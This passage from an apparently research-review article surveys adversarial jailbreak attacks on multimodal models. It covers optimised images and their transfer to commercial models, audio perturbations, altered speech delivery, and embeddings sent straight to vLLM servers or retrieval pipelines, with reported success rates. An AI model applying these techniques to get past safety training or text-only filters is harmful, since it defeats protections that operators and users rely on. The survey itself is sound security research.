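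The first results came in 2023, when Carlini and colleagues found that the text attacks of the time mostly failed on safety-trained models, but that altered images could cause models with image input to produce toxic text. In the same year, Qi, Huang and colleagues optimised a single image to make a model more likely to output a small collection of derogatory text. The image also made the model comply with many harmful requests, much like a universal block of vectors. Both groups had access to the models' weights.

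Newer open models remain vulnerable to attackers who have the weights. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 84% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 86% on InternVL3.5-8B and 98% on Gemma-3-12B. On at least one of these models, the best earlier attack succeeded 68 percentage points less often, so that model can't simply have been complying with every harmful request.

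They also found that working images need not be isolated points. They took two images that each jailbroke Qwen3-VL, x₁ and x₂, and connected them by a curve:

x(u) = (1 − u)²x₁ + 2u(1 − u)x_c + u²x₂, with u from 0 to 1

They optimised the point x_c, which bends the curve, to keep the loss low along its whole length. All 21 images they sampled from the curve worked, compared with 12 of 21 on the straight line between the same endpoints. One pair of images can't show how large such regions usually are, but a service that blocks only known attack images would probably miss many others.

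Safety training with images has the same kind of gap as safety training with text. Yin and colleagues tested a LLaVA model that other researchers had trained to refuse harmful combinations of images and questions. The model resisted FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request in the image, but it did not resist optimised pixels.

### Can image attacks reach private models?

Groups led by Schaeffer and by Rando reported in 2024 that image jailbreaks hardly transferred between models. According to Gupta and colleagues, this was true even when the attackers optimised an image against eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues then tried text on the same set of research models, which combine various encoders and language models. They optimised a suffix of ordinary tokens against two models at a time and tested it on the other 14. Success rates on the unseen models ranged from 0 to 100%,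 and were often higher when the language model came from the same family as one of the two used for optimisation.

They attribute the difference to the projection, because no two of their models represented pictures the same way just after that step. When they optimised the projected vectors directly against the language model, the attack did transfer to other image models. Someone who can only upload pictures has no direct access to those vectors.

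A picture is also input data from the user's point of view, so the division between data and representations is not clean. The proof implies that two models that responded identically to every picture would be equally vulnerable to any given picture. Whether an attack transfers between two models seems to depend on whether they respond alike to whatever the attacker controls. Separately trained models respond alike to ordinary words, but apparently much less alike to fragile patterns of pixels.

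Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) support this reading in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, attributing the earlier failures to images that fit one model too closely. They rotate, resize and move the picture at random during optimisation and penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours sturdy patterns, such as letters and shapes, over fine noise. They also reward answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. An image that they optimised on a single open model worked on unseen models more often than images from earlier gradient-based attacks. They tested six open models and three commercial ones, but the commercial ones were all small, low-cost versions, such as GPT-4.1-nano.

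Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested larger commercial models and beat FigStep's success rate by 24.7 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27.3 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since FigStep's rate can't be below zero, their attack must have succeeded at least about a quarter of the time on both. This is the best evidence that optimised images can affect strong private models. However, the method first trains two small classifiers for each target model, one to predict whether the model will answer and the other to predict whether the answer will be harmful. Training them requires a record of how the target responded to earlier jailbreak images. The attack therefore doesn't rely on transfer alone, and a company might notice the preparatory queries.

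### Sound

Speech models accept non-token embeddings in the same way. Qwen2-Audio, an open model, uses the encoder from OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser to turn recordings into vectors. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) looks for a single disturbance that steers the model when added to any recording, and optimises it against the encoder alone. Whisper is public, so if the approach worked generally, a company that kept its language model private but used a public encoder would lose part of its protection. The study used only Qwen2-Audio, so it doesn't show whether the approach works on other models.

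Other attacks attach the same optimised snippet of sound to any spoken request, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the user will say. *Acoustic Interference* (2026), which reviews this work, describes one method that optimises the snippet on open models and then uses it against private ones.

An optimised recording can sound harmless to a person. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), five listeners correctly identified the innocent spoken content of all 66 altered clips. Larger alterations did not always make the attack more successful, which resembles how success peaks at a middle level of embedding noise. The attack often survived AAC compression and moderate background noise, but MP3 compression and lowering the sampling rate to 8 kHz weakened it considerably on the Qwen models. Telephone calls traditionally use that rate, so the attack might work less well over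 the phone than as an uploaded file.

Changing how a request is spoken may work better against private models than adding artificial noise. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) alters the tone and phrasing of spoken requests. On GPT-4o Realtime, this raised the success rate of an existing audio attack on JailbreakBench from 87% to 96.3%. The paper also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and concluded that changes in delivery transfer better between models than direct changes to the sound wave. Both models are now several generations old, but the result fits the pattern in images, where the attacks that transfer best use features that different models recognise. Such an attack is more like persuasion by text than the injection of arbitrary vectors, because the encoder processes the input as it normally would.

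### Servers and retrieval systems that take in vectors

A few services let users bypass the encoder and send embeddings directly. vLLM accepts them in its text-completion and chat interfaces, but only if the operator turns the feature on. In a chat, any message can mix embeddings with ordinary text. According to *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests*, an automated answer on vLLM's user forum, vLLM also accepts precomputed image, video and audio embeddings. If so, a user could skip the encoder and its restrictions.

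This gives an attacker nearly the same access as running the model locally. Many operators use vLLM to serve open-weight models, so the attacker can download the same model, optimise vectors on it and send them to the server. The attack then doesn't need to transfer to a different model. A safety filter that checks only text would also miss the vectors' content.

vLLM's documentation tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, but the stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape can crash the server. Refusals don't come into it. The documented security problem is also of this ordinary kind. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database from November 2025, some versions of vLLM loaded user-supplied embeddings without enough checks. A malicious file could crash the server and possibly run the attacker's code on it.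 The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11.1. There seems to be no public record of anyone using prompt embeddings to get past the refusals of a hosted service.

NVIDIA presents the same feature partly as a way to protect privacy, because users can convert sensitive text into embeddings before sending it. This use can conflict with safety checks. The server can recover the text if the vectors come straight from a public embedding table, but if the user disguises them well enough to prevent this, the server can no longer check that they match real tokens. NVIDIA's design includes an intermediate program that checks requests and converts text into embeddings. An operator could let users send only text to that program and keep the embedding interface for internal use.

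Retrieval systems, which look up documents to help a model answer, are another possible route. Many paste the retrieved text into the prompt, where it is tokenised. Others insert encoded documents as vectors, and AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* lists retrieval pipelines as a use for direct embedding input. Fort argues that inserting vectors lets whoever controls the pipeline choose the model's internal vectors. This is true of the operator, or of someone who has broken into the system. A person who can only add a document to the collection is in much the same position as someone who uploads a picture, because an encoder processes the document before it reaches the model. Fort's paper doesn't test a retrieval system, so it is unknown how much harm a planted document could do this way.
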